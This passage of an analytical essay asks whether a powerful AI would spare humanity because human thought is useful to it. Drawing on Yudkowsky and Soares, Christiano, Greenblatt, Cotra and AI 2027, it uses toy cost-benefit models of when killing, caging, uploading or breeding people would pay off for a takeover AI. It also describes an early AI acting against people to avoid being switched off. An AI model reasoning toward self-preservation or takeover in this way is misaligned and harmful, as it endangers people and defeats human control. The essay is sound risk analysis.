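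A Young AI would also have a reason to act quickly against people, because they would be most able to switch it off at the stage when it knew least about what they might be good for. Turchin recognizes this danger and says that being switched off would be a billion times worse for the AI than going without the atoms in people's bodies. He replies that trying to kill everyone would provoke more resistance, that the AI could protect itself by becoming too hard to destroy, and that people would willingly trade with it, for example in return for life-extending medicine. Those may be good reasons for a weak AI to leave people alone, but none depends on what it could learn from them.

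The option-value argument works for almost any long-term goal, as long as the AI is uncertain about what will help it achieve that goal. It does not apply to an AI that can achieve its goal within a week or is already sure it will never need people.

### An AI that finds people interesting

The arguments about aliens and unknown uses take an AI's goals as given. Developers could instead try to build a curious AI, hoping it would find people too interesting to destroy.

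Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he described it as a way to make AI systems invent their own goals and experiments, with rewards for solving problems they couldn't solve before. In an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that advanced AI systems would be fascinated by people and by their own origins as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he expected them to be much more interested in one another.

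When Elon Musk introduced his new company, xAI, in July 2023, he proposed making AI safe by training it to be "maximally curious" and "truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

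The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely fare well as a result. An AI that began by studying contented people might stop once it had learned what it wanted, just as researchers who built colonies of happy rats later went back to other experiments. It might also find it more efficient to scan everyone, dispose of the originals and study simulations. Its interests might also differ from ours, and it could find human fingerprints endlessly varied but human cooking trivial.

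How long an AI would find people interesting depends on how it measures interest. A reward for surprise would favour noise, as it would have in the self-play experiments with generated programs. Schmidhuber's approach suggests rewarding the AI for improving its predictions instead.

Suppose human life contains 1,000 units of pattern that the AI hasn't learned yet, the AI learns half of what remains each year, and people add 10 new units a year by inventing and changing things. The AI learns 500 units in the first year, 255 in the second and about 133 in the third. By the tenth year it learns only 11, and from then on the number stays just above 10. By then, the AI's interest in people depends almost entirely on how fast they produce something new, rather than on the original stock of human culture. To hold its interest, they would have to keep producing more new pattern than anything else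 the AI could study or make. Schmidhuber in effect predicts that they won't when he says AI systems will come to prefer each other's company.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same prediction with more confidence. They think that for almost any values an AI might have, the most fascinating minds it could study or build would not be human. They also doubt that a superintelligence would be curious in the human sense. Chess programs win without feeling determined to win, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses and learn about the world because doing so was useful, without enjoying it.

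A developer who still wanted a curious AI would have to get curiosity into it reliably. Training rewards behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour until the system becomes powerful. Astral Codex Ten gives three examples of goals that might pass for curiosity during training:

| What the AI might really want | Why it could pass the tests | What it might do with enough power |
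|---|---|---|
| To know the position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on those that interest people | It explores lost Mayan cities and the moons of Neptune | Empty the solar system, so that there is nothing left to be unsure about |
| To understand the things that already exist | It investigates whatever it finds | Stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters |
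| To be surrounded by complexity, as information theory measures it | It prefers people to moon rocks | Replace people with random noise |

Musk also wanted to avoid moral rules because he worried that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite. Alexander doubts this happens much, but adds that if it did, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities. He also thinks choosing curiosity doesn't avoid the problem of whose values to use, because Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal. An AI that followed orders could try being curious and stop when somebody told it to, whereas an AI with curiosity as its ultimate goal might refuse to stop.

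The idea's supporters no longer seem to rely on it to keep people safe, if they ever did. Schmidhuber expects people to survive mainly because he thinks AI systems will leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He also notes that people are much cleverer than frogs, and there are still plenty of frogs. This argument relies on AI systems being indifferent to people, and he admits that people have wiped out many species by accident. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Musk's recent remarks that Musk is no longer especially concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AI systems that remain are conscious and intelligent.

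## Whether a use for human thought would keep people alive and free

Suppose that one of these arguments succeeds, and a powerful AI does have a use for human thought. It could still decide that the benefit isn't worth the cost, make do with recordings, keep a few hundred people instead of eight billion, or keep them locked up. For its interest to protect humanity, five more things have to be true:

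1. What people add is worth more to the AI than the best other use of the same resources.
2. It stays worth more as the AI learns.
3. Only living people can supply it, so records, brain scans and simulations won't do.
4. The AI needs a lot of people.
5. It needs them to be free and well.

If each of these had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 17% chance that all five were true. People could also survive for reasons other than their usefulness, such as the AI caring about them.

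### The years in which AI can't do without people

Today's AI systems would soon stop working without people. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that human workers run the electricity grid, that the processors AI runs on last about five to seven years, and that much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in engineers' heads. If an AI with long-term goals killed everyone now, it would probably stop running before it could achieve them. It could first practise running power stations and chip factories, but people would notice that much more easily than a lie about its goals.

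Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines the point at which this dependence ends. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair the grid, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings, and would eventually have to invent new technology as materials ran short. In January 2026 Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

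The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He and Cotra disagree mostly about robots in their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee doubts that robot hands are close to matching human ones, and he thinks a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no substitute for a human body that can work for decades. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and that a very capable AI might bypass robots by designing tiny machines that copy themselves.

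This dependence is mostly on human labour, but partly on human thought. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. The market for expert data is already turning some of what specialists know into training material.

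AI may therefore stop needing human thought before it stops needing human physical labor. Lee expects that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines an escaped AI paying people to wear sensor gloves so that it can guide their work and collect training data. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, an AI directs factory workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses in 2028, then kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots have made people unnecessary.

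AI's dependence on people also protects them only from extinction. Cotra thinks an AI could take over the world and keep control while it still relied on people for physical tasks. She guesses that AI systems now need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but thinks that number could fall to a few thousand workers, coerced or willing. Lee thinks it will stay far higher, because someone has to be on hand at every mine and telephone pole for the 1% of the job that a robot can't do.

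Mutualism, a relationship that benefits two species, can restrain the stronger one. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone. The likely reason is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could wipe out honeybees but protect them instead, because bees pollinate crops. But wolves can't make a substitute for the monkeys, and farmers have no cheap machine that pollinates an orchard. Working horses lost this kind of protection once engines could do their job.

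Cotra also describes a stage well past self-sufficiency, when people would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal. An AI at that stage would have no use for human labour but might still want to know what people think.

### When an AI would stop paying for human thought

The villager's answer about the flood was valuable because it could change one decision. An AI may be able to consult people every year, so let *V_t* be the expected value of what it would learn from them in year *t*, measured in the same way but given everything it already knows by then. The AI gains by keeping people for another year if *V_t* is greater than *c*, the value of what it could otherwise achieve with the same matter, energy and time. *V_t* tends to fall over the years because the AI has less left to ask about.

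In an example with invented numbers, people's advice about which experiments to try is worth 1,000 units to an AI in the first year. Each year the AI learns to supply 30% of the remaining advice itself, so the value drops to 700 units in the second year and 490 in the third. Keeping people uses resources worth 100 units a year. Their advice is worth 118 units in year seven and 82 in year eight, so the AI stops keeping them after seven years.

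Suppose people also keep coming up with new ideas, worth *s* units a year. If *r* is the share of the older value that survives each year (0.7 in this case), then

$$V_t = s + (V_1 - s)\,r^{\,t-1}$$

| Cost of keeping people, per year | Value of their new ideas, per year | Last year in which they are worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 46 |
| 100 | 50 | 9 |
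| 100 | 150 | No end |
| 10 | 50 | No end |

If people produce nothing new, cutting the cost of keeping them only delays the point at which the AI has reason to stop. Each tenfold cut adds about six and a half years, so even a millionfold cut adds only 39. But if people's new ideas are worth more than their upkeep, the AI never has a reason to stop keeping them, and the lower the upkeep, the fewer new ideas this requires.

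But the new ideas have to serve the AI's goal. A new style of music changes human culture but doesn't help an AI make paperclips. The value of *s* could also fall over time, as the AI gets better at predicting people's ideas or at having them first.

An AI might also keep people past the stopping point because it can't undo killing them. In year eight of the first case, keeping them loses 18 units. If each extra year brought a 2% chance of discovering a new use worth 1,000 units, waiting would be worth 20 units, so the AI would wait. In year nine the loss is 42 units, and it would stop. People gain one year from the AI's caution in this case, but they would gain far more if keeping them took very few resources.

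### Whether people would cost almost nothing

A person needs about 100 watts of power to live, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is a tiny amount for an AI that can collect the energy of a star. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky agrees that the amount is tiny but argues that this would not save anyone. He estimates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily pay but would need a reason to give.

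In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that most people don't give the nearest anthill the little sugar it would take to keep it well fed. They also think an AI would have to give up more than sunlight to preserve humans. It would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the ground to build space probes. Leaving those resources alone would delay its spread into space, and more galaxies move out of its reach all the time as the universe expands.

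Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies willingly spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment. Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually obtain as a result.

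Yudkowsky's comparison shows that an AI wouldn't have a reason to keep people alive just because doing so would take few of its resources. But an AI with a use for human thought would have a reason, and how little people need would then matter a great deal. If keeping them took a billionth of its resources, it would be worthwhile as long as their thoughts improved its results by more than a billionth. Another commenter on Soares's post similarly objected that he had left out people's value for trade and science.

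This is the best reply to the claim that people would be too great a burden, but it doesn't apply to every AI. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI might consider a month's delay a serious loss. An AI might also never get round to something so minor, since people and organisations are rarely good at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their other work.

An AI that kept people alive would also have to guard against them. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it. One commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person wouldn't take many resources compared with the person's own upkeep. That seems right for an AI with overwhelming power, but a weaker one might not survive a mistake in guarding people.

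Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems with goals of their own took over, about half of all people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that such systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A reader who shares many of his intuitions puts that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. Both estimates concern motives that come from the AI's own preferences or from deals with others who care about people, such as aliens, so neither is evidence about the value of human thought.

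### Records, brain scans and simulations as substitutes

An AI could also get the same knowledge with fewer resources than it takes to keep people's bodies alive. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads, which are scanned brains running as software, might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, while keeping their bodies alive would take at most a billionth.

Suppose human thought is worth five billionths of the AI's resources and keeping people alive takes the full billionth. The AI would gain four billionths. If uploads supplied 99% of the same value, it would gain about 4.95 billionths, so it would choose uploads. Living people would be the better choice only if uploads missed more than about a fifth of the value.

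Some substitutes for living people would miss more than others. A model that predicts people's answers can respond to new questions, which stored text can't, but it goes out of date, and someone has to check it against fresh answers. A running brain scan, if anyone could make one, might be able to think about new problems and change its mind, unlike either of these, and a community of scanned minds might develop its own culture. An AI could then get new human thought without any living human bodies.

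In *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival", so the AI could still consult people without keeping anyone alive. Even an AI with a slight motive to save people might do so in a way that takes few resources. Greenblatt mentions a case in which the AI boils the oceans and destroys the rest of life on Earth while keeping people in a shelter.

A simulation good enough to replace people may also be a mind that can suffer. Arbital, an online reference work, points out that the best model of a person may itself be a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "mindcrime" for the moral catastrophe of trapping enormous numbers of conscious beings inside a machine's code. If an AI relied on such simulations, human minds would continue in a sense, but the AI could copy, pause or delete them whenever that was useful.

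### How many people an AI would need

An AI that needed living people might not need many. Suppose it wants to know an average, such as how well people tolerate a new drug. If it studies *N* people, the remaining error costs it *A*/*N*, and supporting them costs *cN*. The total is lowest when

$$N = \sqrt{A/c}$$

If *A* is a million units and each person costs one unit (both figures are invented), the best number of people is 1,000. If the cost per person falls to a hundredth of a unit, the best number rises only to 10,000. It would reach eight billion only if each person cost one 64-trillionth of a unit.

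An AI looking for the single best idea has more reason to keep a large population. If the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 ideas will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Eight million times as many people would only double the best idea's distance from the average. The gain could still be worth a lot if the very best ideas are far more valuable than good ones, as they sometimes are in science. A large society also produces fashions, institutions and disputes that a few hundred people couldn't. An AI with a use for these would need more people, though perhaps not everyone now alive.

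### What happened to the hens

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who are useful to an AI with hens kept for their eggs. A baker who needs eggs has a reason to keep hens alive, but not to let them out of a cage. For now, hens are the cheapest way to make eggs, so egg producers can't do without them. Factory farms still keep them in terrible conditions, because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster, and some chickens bred for meat grow such large breasts that they can't walk.

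Farms sometimes treat hens better, but only because some people care about hens as well as cheap eggs. The need for an animal may also end. Companies are trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect there to be far fewer cows if those companies succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry and regards human beings as wonderful examples of it. The AI could still get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the clones using few resources than by letting today's people live as they please. They think the same is true of an AI that values truth, so they object to Musk's plan for a curious AI. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they call free and happy people "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths.

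The efficiency argument is powerful because it applies even if people are useful to an AI. It depends only on whether a capable AI could find a better arrangement than present-day human life, which nobody designed to produce knowledge for an AI.

*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a forum essay, argues that an AI that wanted to learn and grow would protect people as sources of information and creativity, much as farmers feed and protect cows, pigs and chickens. A reader replied that farms kill male chicks at birth because they will never lay eggs, and starve ageing hens to get more eggs. The reader expected an AI to breed people clever enough to repair it but not clever enough to fight it.

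### Whether free people would give better data

One weakness in the comparison with hens is that fear may make people say whatever seems safest, while it doesn't make a hen's eggs any worse. Captives with nothing to do except answer questions might also have fewer new experiences to think about. If freedom improves what people can tell an AI, the AI has a reason to keep them free.

Whether that reason is strong enough depends on the resources needed to keep people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a free person's thoughts are worth 10 units a year and a captive's are worth 6. If keeping a free person uses 5 units a year and keeping a captive uses half a unit, the captive leaves the larger surplus, 5.5 units compared with 5. If both needed only a thousandth as much, the free person would leave almost 10 units and the captive almost 6. So the less people need, the more likely it is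 that better data from free people outweighs their extra upkeep. If free people did give an AI better data and keeping them used very little of its resources, it would have a selfish reason to leave them free.

A need for human data would give an AI a reason to keep people free only if freedom improved the data it wanted. If it wanted to learn how free societies invent things, locking people up would ruin the evidence. But if it wanted people to say which of two poems they prefer, or how a drug makes them feel, comfortable captives might do just as well, especially if they didn't know they were captives. Free people are also more dangerous. The reader who objected to the farming comparison thought that any AI that kept free people around would be risking its existence, and that their being fun to talk to and good at repairs might not justify the risk.

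An AI could also get good data from unhappy people. Another reader of the same essay recalled Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike, while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. An AI trying to learn as much as possible might find more variety in misery and put people into awful situations because those situations were new. Researchers usually identify causes by changing something and watching the result, so an AI studying how people respond to famine would have a reason to start one.

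### When more than one AI holds power

If several AI systems shared power, only one would need to have a use for human thought, as long as it could protect people or give the others resources in exchange for leaving people alone. This would take less than a billionth of total resources, so even a fairly weak system could do it. Greenblatt counts such trades among the reasons to expect some people to survive.

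Rivalry could also mean that AIs have to give up far more to keep people alive. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A united group of AIs would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days, but an AI in a race could lose a large part of its share. Greenblatt has the same worry about AIs that compete in an industrial race and can't agree to slow down.

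AI systems that reach an agreement may leave people out of it. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems propose a joint successor that is supposed to serve both countries but serves the two systems' own goals. Other AIs also compete with people to supply new ideas. Claude needed an outside idea to solve the invariant subspace problem, and it got one from OpenAI's model.

### What usefulness would leave unprotected

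Even an AI that needed large numbers of living, free people would value each of them only for what they added to its data, and that value would fall as it came to know them better. It would have little reason to look after people who think much as others do, since it could already predict their answers, or people with severe dementia, who may be unable to answer at all.

The AI would also have no reason to respect a refusal, because a person who wants privacy or is tired of answering questions is a worse source of data than one who cooperates. It could let people run their daily lives while still making every decision about their future. It could also keep changing their society to make it more informative, for example by setting groups against each other to see what they would do.

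The AI might also change people themselves. In the last scene of *AI 2027*, everyone is dead, but the AI has engineered human-like creatures that differ from people as corgis differ from wolves. They sit in office-like rooms all day, reading reports of what the AI is doing and approving all of it, so the AI gets the approval it sought without needing people.
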